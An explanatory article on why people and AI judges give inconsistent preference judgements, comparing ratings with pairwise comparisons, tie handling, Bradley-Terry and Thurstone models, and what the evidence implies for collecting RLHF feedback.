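# Why people give inconsistent preference judgements, and what this means for collecting feedback to align AI models

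## What annotators are asked to do and what counts as inconsistent

Developers of AI chat assistants train them partly on people's judgements of which responses are better. The large language model behind an assistant first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. This makes it fluent, but later training has to make it reliably helpful and accurate. Developers don't need human judgements when a computer can check the output, as with a sum or a program that must pass tests. There is no comparable check for a clear explanation or a well-judged tone, so developers ask people. The standard method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the main intuition behind it is that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

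People's judgements often conflict. Someone may score one response higher and then pick the other in a direct comparison, choose differently on another day, or favour whichever response appears first on the screen. The usual training methods treat all these judgements as evidence about a single hidden quantity, how good each response is. How much harm the conflicts do depends on what causes them.

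AI developers still use human judgements in 2026, alongside automatic checks and judgements by other AI models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, crowd workers help improve the company's models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, lists human-preference data among the training material. Lambert notes that people outside the companies don't know how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI. People also judge finished models. On Arena, a public website, visitors choose between responses from two anonymous models, and the site turns their votes into a leaderboard. Arena's *FAQ* explains that developers also submit unreleased models under codenames.

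### From a prompt to a trained model

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) ran the whole process on a small scale. They gathered about 5,200 prompts (questions and instructions of the sort a user might type) and had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, write five responses to each. They then collected judgements from annotators, the people a developer pays or asks to judge responses, using two protocols, or formats for giving judgements. Under the rating protocol, an annotator scored a single response from 1 to 7. Under the comparison protocol, an annotator saw two responses to the same prompt and chose the better one or answered "equal". The instructions for both protocols named accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and left room for the annotator's own opinion.

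Human judgements are expensive, so most of the labels in this experiment came from an AI model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, which supplied 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons. Twenty-six crowd workers added 4,000 ratings and 2,000 comparisons. Bansal and colleagues studied how people judge using the human judgements, but used only the AI's judgements for training.

The next stage is to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and produces one number, the reward. With ratings, training adjusts the reward model until its output is close to the annotators' scores. With comparisons, the reward model scores both responses, and training raises the preferred one's score relative to the other's. Bansal and colleagues then used the reward model in the simplest way, generating 64 responses to each new prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. A developer can instead use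 reinforcement learning to adjust the language model itself so that high-reward responses become more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

Lambert reports that most developers train on comparisons and keep ratings as side information. Annotators often make these comparisons on a graded scale. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", while Anthropic's early work used eight points with no midpoint, so annotators had to favour one response. Before training the reward model, developers commonly reduce these grades to a winner and a loser. The resulting label is only relative, so a winning response may still be wrong if the other was worse.

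### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from winners and losers to scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and which Arena also uses for its leaderboard. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the rewards of responses A and B. Then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

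If A's reward is higher than B's by 1, the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, that an annotator picks A. An annotator who follows the formula therefore picks B about one time in four, without changing their mind about which is better. Two independent verdicts on the same pair should match about 61% of the time, since both favour A with probability 0.73 × 0.73 and both favour B with probability 0.27 × 0.27.

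| Difference in reward | Better response wins | Two independent verdicts match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

Training applies the formula in reverse, looking for the rewards that make the observed verdicts most probable. It does this by minimising the sum of the negative logarithms of the verdicts' probabilities. If A's reward is currently 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Out of 100 verdicts with 73 for A, the total penalty is lowest at a difference of ln(73/27), or almost exactly 1. Some disagreement is useful because if all 100 verdicts went to A, the data would show which response is better but put no upper limit on the difference.

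The preference probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward leaves them unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns engineers that a single reward therefore can't be read as the probability that a response is good.

The formula makes the strong assumption that each response to a given prompt has one fixed reward, regardless of who judges it, on what day, in what order the responses appear, or which other responses are on offer. Using ratings and comparisons together also requires assuming that both reflect this same reward. The formula does not allow for ties, so Bansal and colleagues dropped every "equal" verdict before training. They had shown GPT-3.5-Turbo each pair in both orders and recorded "equal" whenever its choice changed with the order, which they did for 47% of the pairs they analysed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide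 to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a single reward has to cover every quality at once, so a safe but unhelpful response and a helpful but risky one must be scored on the same scale.

Few researchers take these assumptions literally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation to a messier process in which fatigue, ambiguity, task instructions, expertise and disagreement about values also shape the labels. The justification for fitting a single score relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that one numerical scale can represent a person's preferences if they meet a few conditions, such as forming a consistent order. Lambert goes further than the textbook in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a 2026 lecture, arguing that the preferences in RLHF meet essentially none of these conditions because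 they drift, depend on framing and are sometimes circular. The formula could still be a useful approximation despite many such violations, depending on which assumption fails and how regularly.

### Five kinds of inconsistency

In an invented example, two annotators, Ana and Ben, judge two responses to the prompt "Why does bread go stale?" Response A correctly explains in two sentences that the starch in the crumb recrystallises. Response B is five friendly paragraphs with storage tips, but it wrongly gives drying as the only cause.

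If Ana picks A and Ben picks B, the annotators disagree. Under the formula, this can happen by chance even if both have the same rewards. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority verdict of three others on 500 pairs and found 62.7% agreement, with half credit when only one side said "equal". Annotators who shared the same rewards, with a difference of 1 in every pair, would score about 65% on a version of that test without ties. So the 62.7% figure doesn't by itself prove that the annotators had different tastes.

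A week later Ana sees the same pair again and picks B. Her self-consistency, the rate at which she repeats her own verdicts, is below 100%, as the formula predicts for any pair whose rewards are close. The formula would fail if her verdicts shifted steadily in one direction, for instance if she favoured long responses more every week, because then the rewards themselves would be changing.

Bansal and colleagues studied a different conflict. Ana gives A a 5 and B a 6 when she judges each response alone, but picks A when she sees them side by side. These judgements conflict only if we assume that ratings measure, perhaps imprecisely, the same reward that decides comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't include ratings, so it doesn't make this assumption. A single conflict could be a mistake in either judgement. But if annotators kept giving B the higher average rating while preferring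 A in comparisons, no single pair of rewards would fit both results.

Suppose Ana sees the same two responses with their positions swapped, and both times she picks the one on the left. A single reversal is again little evidence against the formula, since someone with a 73% preference for A will often reverse by chance. But the formula requires A to win equally often from either side, so a lasting advantage for the left-hand response over many pairs would violate it.

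For the last kind, add a response C, which is vague but correct and pleasant to read. Ana prefers A to B because B has an error, B to C because B has more detail, and C to A because A is curt. Her choices form a cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says cycles usually arise this way, with a different quality deciding each comparison, and counts them as violations of the formula. But a single cycle doesn't necessarily violate the formula, because it can occur by chance. If the three rewards are spaced 1 apart and each verdict is independent, chance produces a cycle about 13% of the time, and 25% of the time if the three responses are equally good. The formula does rule out a cycle in the probabilities, where A beats B more than half the time, B beats C more than half the time and C beats A more than half the time.

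Pooled data can contain a stable cycle even when every annotator is consistent. If Ana ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and a third annotator ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

In all of these cases, a single odd verdict is compatible with the formula. Only the frequency of such verdicts can count against it, so researchers need to collect repeated judgements, deliberately varying the order, protocol or occasion, before calling an inconsistency more than chance.

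### Random error, systematic effects and taste

Random error is variation that favours no particular kind of response, so it averages out over many judgements. If the true difference between A and B is 1, an estimate from 100 independent comparisons will typically be off by about 0.23, and an estimate from 10,000 by about 0.02. A developer can reduce random error by paying for more judgements, but this is expensive because halving the error takes four times as many.

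A systematic effect pushes judgements in a predictable direction, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. Suppose that showing a response first adds 0.5 in its favour and that the developer always shows A first. As comparisons accumulate, the estimated difference settles at 1.5 instead of 1, and A's estimated share of the choices is 82% instead of 73%. The same applies to any quality, such as length or confident phrasing, that one protocol makes more noticeable than another does.

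Annotators can also disagree because their tastes differ, without anyone making an error. If Ana wants a short correct answer and Ben wants storage tips and forgives the slip, each may give the same verdict every time, and averaging their judgements produces a compromise that may suit neither of them. When comparisons are anonymous and each person judges a pair only once, differences of taste can look just like random error: if 73% of annotators always choose A, the data look the same as if everyone wavered and chose A 73% of the time. Asking each person again would separate the two cases, at least for this pair, because people with fixed tastes would always repeat their choice, while waverers would repeat theirs only 61% of the time. Recovering the whole mix of preferences in a varied group is harder. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of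 two responses cannot do this, and that rankings of three or more are necessary.

Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and comparisons conflicted for roughly 60% of pairs, and they left the "cognitive underpinnings" of the conflict to future research. Their human data could not have identified the cause, because thirteen annotators gave the ratings and another thirteen made the comparisons, which mixes any effect of the protocol with chance and differences between people. Psychologists have long studied the possible explanations in other settings. People may waver at random, or differ in how they turn an impression into a number. They may give weight to different qualities when they see two responses side by side, or react to the other options and the order in which they appear. Some may have no settled preference until they are asked for one.

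## How far ratings and comparisons of the same responses disagree

The 60% figure includes several kinds of disagreement, most of them milder than the case of Ana, who scored B higher and then chose A. In the human data, ratings and comparisons gave opposite winners for only 14.2% of pairs. Far more often, one protocol produced a tie and the other a winner. How serious this is depends on what the ties mean and how often annotators using the same protocol would have disagreed anyway.

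### The human verdicts on 500 pairs

Bansal and colleagues randomly picked 500 pairs of responses that GPT-3.5-Turbo had already compared. Both responses in a pair were Alpaca-7B's answers to the same prompt, and they averaged about 50 words. The annotators worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, for $18 an hour. Four people from one group compared each pair. Four people from a second group rated each response on its own, not necessarily the same four for both responses in a pair. On average, people in the first group judged about 150 pairs each, and people in the second gave about 300 ratings each.

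To compare the two protocols, the researchers converted ratings into preferences by counting the response with the higher score as the winner and equal scores as a tie. For comparisons, they took the majority vote of three annotators, choosing at random when all three gave different answers. For ratings, they averaged three annotators' scores and rounded to the nearest whole number. The table shows the share of pairs with each combination of verdicts from the two protocols.

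| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: response 1 wins | Comparison: response 2 wins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% | 40.8% |
| Ratings: response 1 wins | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 29.1% |
| Ratings: response 2 wins | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
| Total | 30.9% | 32.0% | 37.1% | |

Adding up the three cells where the verdicts match gives 40.6% agreement, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

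Some of this agreement would occur even if the two sets of verdicts had nothing to do with each other. Ratings tied for 40.8% of pairs and comparisons for 30.9%, so unrelated verdicts would both be ties for 0.408 × 0.309, or 12.6%, of pairs. The same calculation for the two possible winners adds another 20.4%, which makes 33.0% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that could have occurred:

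$$\kappa = \frac{0.406 - 0.330}{1 - 0.330} \approx 0.11$$

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, so 0.11 is very low. Comparing the observed shares with those expected by chance shows where this small amount of agreement comes from.

| Outcome | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both protocols tie | 13.3% | 12.6% |
| Both name the same winner | 27.3% | 20.4% |
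| One ties, the other names a winner | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| They name opposite winners | 14.2% | 20.4% |

Ties in one protocol hardly predict ties in the other. Comparisons tied on 33% of the pairs whose ratings tied, and on 31% of all pairs. Almost all the agreement beyond chance comes from pairs where both protocols named a winner, and they named the same one in 66% of those pairs. That rate would be unsurprising even if both protocols measured exactly the same reward, because under the Bradley-Terry model two independent verdicts agree that often when the responses' rewards differ by about 1.3.

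GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than the people. Its ratings and comparisons agreed for 42.0% of 42,000 pairs. For 49.1%, one was a tie and the other favoured one response, and for 8.9% they favoured opposite responses. The model gave so many ties that chance would produce 38% agreement, so its kappa is about 0.06. (The conflict rate is 59.4% for people and 58% for the model, but the paper's introduction swaps the two.) GPT-4, a stronger model, still had a conflict rate of 50%.

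### Where the ties come from

A person who sees two responses together can decide that they are equally good, but when people rate one response at a time, a tie only appears later, when a researcher compares the scores. The researchers also discouraged ties in the comparisons by labelling that option "Use Sparingly", and had no equivalent way to discourage them in the ratings.

The two kinds of tie have even less in common for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Its comparisons counted as ties when its choice changed with the order of the responses, and its ratings tied when both responses got the same score, which happened easily because most of its scores were 5s and 6s.

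Averaging and rounding probably created many of the ties in the human ratings. Bansal and colleagues state the rounding rule where they measure agreement between people, and their examples of conflicting verdicts fit it. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 became a 4, and scores of 7, 6 and 7 became a 7. Suppose three people give one response 5, 5 and 6, and three people give the other 4, 5 and 5. The averages are 5.33 and 4.67, but both round to 5, so the responses tie despite a gap of two thirds of a point.

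An invented distribution shows roughly how much rounding matters. Suppose that 10% of ratings are 3s, 10% are 4s, 25% are 5s, 30% are 6s and 25% are 7s, and that every rating is an independent draw. This roughly matches the human data, where about 80% of ratings were above 4 and many were 7s. Two single ratings would then be equal 24% of the time. Two averages of three ratings would be equal only 13% of the time, because averages can fall between whole numbers. Rounding the averages raises the share of ties to 37%, because averaging has also pulled most of the scores towards 5 and 6. Real responses differ in quality, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but rounding could produce a tie rate like the 40.8% in the data.

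Keeping the unrounded averages might not have made the two protocols agree more. In 27.5% of pairs, the ratings tied but the comparison had a winner. Unrounded averages would turn some of these into agreements and others into reversals. They would also break the rating ties in many of the 13.3% of pairs where both protocols tied, and those pairs would no longer count as agreements.

### How much people disagree within one protocol

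The 40.6% figure gives no credit when one judgement is a tie and the other favours one response, whereas the 62.7% agreement between people who all made comparisons gives half credit in such cases. Giving half credit in the table above raises agreement to 63.1% (40.6% plus half of 45.0%). So changing both the people and the protocol led to no more disagreement than changing the people alone.

This suggests that much of the conflict is the ordinary disagreement that any two sets of annotators would show. The evidence isn't conclusive, partly because the two numbers compare different things. The 63.1% compares one group's verdict with another group's, while the 62.7% compares a single person's with a group's. Group verdicts are more reliable. If an individual picks the better response 73% of the time, a majority of three picks it 82% of the time. An individual would then match a group in 65%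 of cases, and two groups would match each other in 71%. The fair baseline for the 63.1% is therefore probably higher than 62.7%, so the protocol may have some effect of its own. However, the ties that rounding adds to the ratings would lower agreement between protocols even if annotators judged quality the same way under both.

Half credit also makes differences hard to see. Unrelated verdicts with the tie rates in the table would score 56% under this rule, and about 55% within the comparison protocol if individuals answer "equal" as often as groups do. Both observed scores are seven or eight points above these chance levels, so even a large effect of protocol would change the score by only a few points.

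Conflicts were more common when the responses were close. The two ratings differed by 1.58 points on average when both protocols gave the same winner, compared with 1.28 when they gave opposite winners. Votes in the comparisons were also more lopsided for pairs without a conflict. Bansal and colleagues suggest that when two responses are about equally good, annotators decide by whichever quality they care about most. Random error would produce the same pattern, because it is more likely to reverse a small difference than a large one.

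Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how much more often people's comparisons disagree when the responses are close in quality. They had 20 graduate students judge responses to 50 questions, with two different students seeing each pair in opposite orders. The two students gave different verdicts on 14.5% of pairs when the responses came from six models of very different ability, and on 33.2% when all the responses came from one model. Bansal and colleagues also took both responses in every pair from one model, which makes agreement harder to reach.

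The larger problem with their human data is still that separate groups gave the ratings and the comparisons. Nobody could have contradicted themselves, and a difference in taste between the groups would look like an effect of the protocol. With only 13 people in each group, a few annotators with unusual tastes could have noticeably affected the result. The researchers found that the conflict rate varied by only 1.6 points depending on which three of the four annotators they used. But any two of these sets of three share at least two people, and every set still came from the same two groups.

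To isolate the effect of the protocol, a study would need the same people to rate and compare the same responses, and to do each twice. The repeats would show how often people disagree with themselves when the protocol stays the same. Only conflict beyond that level would be evidence that the protocol changes their judgement. Conflict may arise even without changing from a score to a choice. When Bansal and colleagues collected ratings of both responses side by side, these conflicted with the separate ratings for 58% of pairs.

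### When the same people rate and compare

Researchers at NVIDIA later collected ratings and comparisons from the same annotators, and the two matched far better. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings by about 1,000 people in the United States, who scored responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. Each annotator rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) contains the comparisons the same people made immediately after rating. Annotators chose one response as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both as invalid but could not call them equal.

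The correlation between strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness scores was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. In Bansal and colleagues' table of human judgements, the correlation is only about 0.20 when each verdict is coded as −1, 0 or 1. The coarser coding lowers that number somewhat, but not enough to explain the gap.

The reported shares also give a rough estimate of how often only one protocol produced a tie. About 27% of the NVIDIA pairs had equal helpfulness scores, but the comparison still had a winner in 45.5% of these, or 12% of all pairs. Another 7.4% of all pairs had different scores but no overall preference. Together, these make up about 20% of pairs, less than half the 45% that Bansal and colleagues found. The protocols usually agreed when the difference was large. When annotators judged one response much better overall, the helpfulness scores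 were 3 or 4 points apart in 93.4% of cases.

Several features of the study's design favoured this close match. Annotators chose between the responses just after scoring them, so they could remember their scores and choose accordingly. The two responses always came from different sources, so they probably differed more in quality than two responses from one small model would. The researchers also appear to have combined several people's judgements before calculating the 0.90 correlation across pairs, so it doesn't show how well each person's ratings matched their own choices.

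The researchers also filtered the data heavily. Between three and five people judged each pair. For the ratings, the team kept the three annotators who agreed most and dropped about 10% of samples because even those three disagreed too much. In all, it excluded about half of the annotations. For the comparisons, it again averaged the three most similar judgements and dropped another 10% of pairs. A version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily was 0.489 for the raw comparisons and 0.843 after these steps. Removing pairs on which people disagree also removes many of the close pairs on which ratings and comparisons are likely to conflict.

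The filtering also affects the 45.5% figure, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues take as support for the idea that comparisons can separate responses that ratings leave tied. Annotators couldn't choose a tie, so a pair ended up without a preference only when the remaining annotators disagreed about which response was slightly better. Three people choosing at random would all pick the same response 25% of the time. But if five people choose at random between two options, at least three always agree, and the researchers kept the three most similar judgements, so these pairs would always appear to have a shared preference. The HelpSteer2 responses had 3.41 annotators each on average. If about one pair in five had five annotators and the rest had three, random choices would look like a shared preference for roughly 40% of pairs. The 45.5% figure is only a little higher, so it is weak evidence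 that annotators saw a difference their ratings had missed.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) controlled the people and the items more tightly in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, though they studied paintings. They had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three genres. The experts rated every painting in their genre from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. They also compared 612 pairs per genre on the same qualities, with ties allowed. The researchers turned each expert's judgements into a ranking and measured how similar the experts' rankings were using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality.

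Each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons for each quality but received only one rating per expert, which could have made the rankings from comparisons steadier. However, Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when both protocols had the same number of judgements. This result is about agreement between experts, so it doesn't show how often an expert's ratings contradict that expert's own comparisons. It does suggest that when the two protocols conflict, more of the noise comes from the ratings. The paper also wrongly cites Bansal and colleagues as having found conflicts within the same annotators. The error is important because they compared two different groups, which doesn't show that people contradict themselves.

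### AI judges

Many developers now use language models to rate and compare responses. The same AI judge can easily do both, but its ratings and comparisons still conflict. Feng and colleagues had 13 models score each response twice, averaged the two scores, and checked whether the response with the higher average also won the direct comparison. It did so 46% to 78% of the time, depending on the judge, when the responses came from models of very different ability, and 20% to 42% of the time when they came from a single model. GPT-5-Chat was the most consistent judge in both conditions.

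A judge that chose at random without ties would match half the time, so rates of 20% to 42% suggest that many of the failures were ties, not reversals. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports ties separately, using GPT-4's preferences as the standard. On a 5-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the preferred response a strictly higher score in 50.1% of pairs. Counting ties as correct raised the figure to 92.6%, so the model tied about 42% of pairs and contradicted GPT-4's preference in only about 7%.

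If coarse scores cause many of the ties, finer scores should reduce the conflict. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TrustJudge* on 10,800 pairs of responses from a wide range of models. Like Bansal and colleagues, they counted a tie in one format and a winner in the other as a conflict. On a 5-point scale, the conflict rate was 23.3% for Llama-3.1-70B, 36.7% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B and 58.8% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained for step-by-step reasoning. The rates for the Llama and GPT judges fell when they scored out of 10 or 100. The researchers also replaced the judge's single score with an average of all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. Together with the 100-point scale, this reduced the conflict rate for Llama-3.1-70B from 23.3% to 14.9%, so coarse scoring accounted for about a third of that model's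 conflicts.

The next table puts the agreement rates together. The studies used different judges, prompts and rules for ties, so only large differences mean much.

| Study | Judge | Source of the responses | Ratings and comparisons agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | One model | 42% |
| Feng and colleagues | GPT-5-Chat | One model | 42% |
| Feng and colleagues | GPT-5-Chat | Six models of varying ability | 78% |
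| Wang, Song and colleagues | GPT-4o | Many models | 72% |

GPT-5-Chat is a far stronger model than GPT-3.5-Turbo, yet for both, ratings matched comparisons 42% of the time when the responses came from a single model. Consistency seems to depend more on how much the responses differ in quality than on how capable the judge is. This matters for training because developers often have one model produce several responses to a prompt and ask which is best.

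AI judges are also much more likely to give two responses the same score than to call them equal in a comparison. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of responses that followed a prompt's formatting instructions equally well and differed only in style, such as how confident they sounded. They asked four AI judges to assess only whether the responses followed the instructions. When rating the responses, the judges gave both the same score for between 85% and 93% of pairs. When comparing them directly, the judges chose a tie for only 2% to 7% of pairs, although the prompt offered that option. The disagreement came from the comparisons, since a tie was the correct answer.

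Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested how stable AI judges' ratings and comparisons are when repeated. The study used 29 tasks, including writing, coding and reasoning, and deliberately paired responses of similar quality, one from GPT-4o and one from GPT-4o-mini. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times and scored each response 50 times from 1 to 10. On average, 13.6% of a judge's comparisons went against its own most common verdict on that pair. In about three tasks out of ten the judge never changed its verdict, but in 28% of tasks more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority.

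The scores barely separated the responses, with an average gap within a pair of 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that having to pick a winner can turn a weak or nonexistent difference into a verdict. That fits the pairs whose verdicts kept changing, but not the typical pair, where only 4% to 6% of verdicts went against the majority. A judge with no basis for choosing would split its verdicts about evenly, so in most tasks something consistently influenced the choice.

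The preference in the comparisons may reflect a real difference in quality that the scores had no room to express, or something irrelevant, such as position. Both sets of responses averaged above 9 out of 10, so even a clearly better response could gain less than a point. Position can't be ruled out either, because Yagubyan reports showing the responses in random order but elsewhere describes response A as the one shown first. Repeating the comparison doesn't distinguish these explanations. In this study, a majority of 11 repeats was enough on average to match the 50-repeat verdict with 95% probability, but if a judge consistently favours one position, the majority will favour it too.

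## Random variation when one person judges the same thing twice

Human annotators also change their verdicts on the same responses, even when they are careful. Psychologists have two standard models of this. Both assume that a person's impression of an option fluctuates, and both lead to the Bradley-Terry formula or something very close to it.

### Why a careful person can reverse a verdict

In the older model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927, a response makes a slightly different impression each time someone reads it, depending on their mood and which details they notice. Someone comparing two responses picks the one that made the better impression on that reading. On most days Ana spots the error in response B's explanation of stale bread and picks A. On a day when she skims the sentence with the error and enjoys the storage tips, she picks B, although her tastes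 haven't changed.

Thurstone assumed that impressions follow a bell curve. Write $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ for the average impressions, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ for their standard deviations (how widely they vary), and $\rho$ for the correlation between them. Then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. In the simplest case, both standard deviations are 1 and the impressions are uncorrelated, so the denominator is √2. If the averages differ by 1, Ana picks the better response 76% of the time, and two of her verdicts conflict 36% of the time. If they differ by 3, her verdicts conflict only 3% of the time. With suitable scaling, these probabilities stay within about one percentage point of Bradley-Terry's.

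The correlation is one reason ratings may be noisier than comparisons. A generous mood improves Ana's impression of both responses, and in a side-by-side comparison the two improvements cancel. In the example with a difference of 1, a correlation of 0.5 raises her chance of picking the better response from 76% to 84%. But if she rates A on a bad day and B on a good one, the change of mood favours B.

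Thurstone's formula doesn't include time. Suppose that Ana gathers many small impressions as she reads and decides once they clearly favour one side. This is the idea behind the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. Her running total of evidence after time t is

$$E(t) = vt + B(t)$$

The drift v is the average rate at which evidence builds up in favour of A, and B(t) is random fluctuation. Ana picks A if the total reaches a threshold a, and B if it reaches −a. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the resulting probability and average decision time:

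$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-2av)} \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

When v is 0, the average time is a². The first formula is exactly the Bradley-Terry model, with 2av as the difference in reward. The next table uses a threshold of 1 and measures time in units of the average for two equally good responses.

| Difference in reward | Better response wins | Two verdicts conflict | Average decision time |
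|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 39% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 88% | 21% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 95% | 9% | 0.60 |

Close pairs therefore produce more reversals and slower decisions. Thurstone's model also predicts the slower decisions if we assume that people keep sampling impressions until the difference is clear. In real annotation, response time is less closely related to preference strength. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that faster answers often go with stronger preferences, but that response time also depends on how quickly the annotator works and how complex the task is.

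Being more careful, which in this model means setting a higher threshold, reduces reversals but takes much longer. If Ana doubles her threshold on a pair with a reward difference of 1, she picks the better response 88% of the time instead of 73%, but takes 3.3 times as long. Even then, if she judges the pair twice, her verdicts will conflict about one time in five. The formula also implies that a reward estimated from comparisons depends on the annotator's caution as well as her preference. A hurried annotator and a patient one may find the evidence equally favourable to A, yet the reward difference estimated from the hurried one's verdicts will be smaller.

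Thinking for longer can't remove every reversal. *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making* explains that researchers usually let the drift vary from one occasion to the next, much like Thurstone's impressions. If Ana reads the question today as a request for storage advice, more thought will only make her surer of B. The evidence may also start closer to one threshold, as *Semantic influences on object detection* describes. If it always starts closer to the threshold for the left-hand response, the effect is systematic.

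### How much disagreement chance alone produces

If someone picks the better response with probability p, two independent verdicts match with probability

$$m = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

and we can recover p from the rate of matches:

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2m-1}}{2}$$

If we ignore the half credit for ties, a p of only about 0.755 would produce the roughly 63% agreement between people making comparisons in Bansal and colleagues' study. A p of about 0.78 would produce the 66% agreement between ratings and comparisons on pairs where both named a winner. Since each verdict behind the 66% figure combined three people's judgements, a p of 0.70 for each person would give the combined verdicts a p of about 0.78.

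These calculations assume that all pairs are equally difficult, but difficulty varies. A match rate of 66% would also result if people were certain about 32% of pairs and guessed at random on the rest. So we can't tell from the rate alone whether annotators waver a little on every pair or a lot on some of them.

Ratings and comparisons may not be equally noisy, so researchers need to know how often people contradict themselves under each protocol before attributing a conflict between the two to a cognitive effect. Suppose both protocols reflect the same preference, but a person picks the better response in 85% of comparisons and rates it higher only 73% of the time. Repeated comparisons would then match 75% of the time and repeated ratings 61% of the time, while a comparison and a rating would match 66% of the time. A researcher who had repeated only the comparisons would see agreement drop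 from 75% to 66% and might wrongly conclude that rating changes what people prefer.

### How often people repeat their own verdicts

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the measurement closest to a chatbot annotator's work. Participants chose between two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both responses, one with access to notes about the participant and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged a total of 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response 68% of the time. Treating the 75 judgements as independent gives a 95% interval of about 57% to 77%, but the true uncertainty is larger because only ten people made them.

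By the formula above, 68% corresponds to a p of 0.80. Some of the mismatches may not have been full reversals, since participants could also answer "about the same". Even so, these people agreed with their own earlier answers about as often as ratings and comparisons agreed in Bansal and colleagues' study when both named a winner. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but random variation could plausibly account for most of the outright reversals between ratings and comparisons.

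Participants repeated 74% of the 46 choices they had first called "much better" and 59% of the 29 they had called "slightly better". Both models predict a difference in this direction, but with so few choices, the 15-point gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless used only the "much better" choices to test their reward model.

People are no more consistent when their own money is at stake. In 1951, Mosteller and Nogee offered people the same bets many times and found that the share they accepted rose gradually with the prize, as Thurstone's curve would predict. People with fixed preferences would have always refused a bet below a certain prize and always accepted it above that prize. In the 1980s, economists such as Camerer, Starmer and Sugden had people repeat choices between gambles, and people reversed roughly a quarter to a third of their choices.

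Researchers who collect labels for language models rarely check how consistently annotators repeat their own labels. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched a database of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported it. They then had sixteen people label 50 items for each of four tasks, such as deciding whether a message was offensive or whether one sentence followed from another, and label the same items again two weeks later.

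Annotators who judged the same item twice gave it the same label 74.2% of the time, give or take about 2 points based on the spread between annotators. The rate ranged from 69% for judging whether a text was positive, negative or objective to 81% for a grammatical task. The most consistent annotator repeated 81.5% of their labels. The researchers had picked items that earlier annotators disagreed about, so the rates for ordinary items may be higher.

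In this experiment, two different people disagreed on 33.3% of items, while a single person judging the same items twice disagreed with themselves on about 26%. On this measure, one person's inconsistency was more than three quarters as large as the disagreement between people. A developer who treated all of that disagreement as differences in opinion would greatly overestimate how much people's opinions differed.

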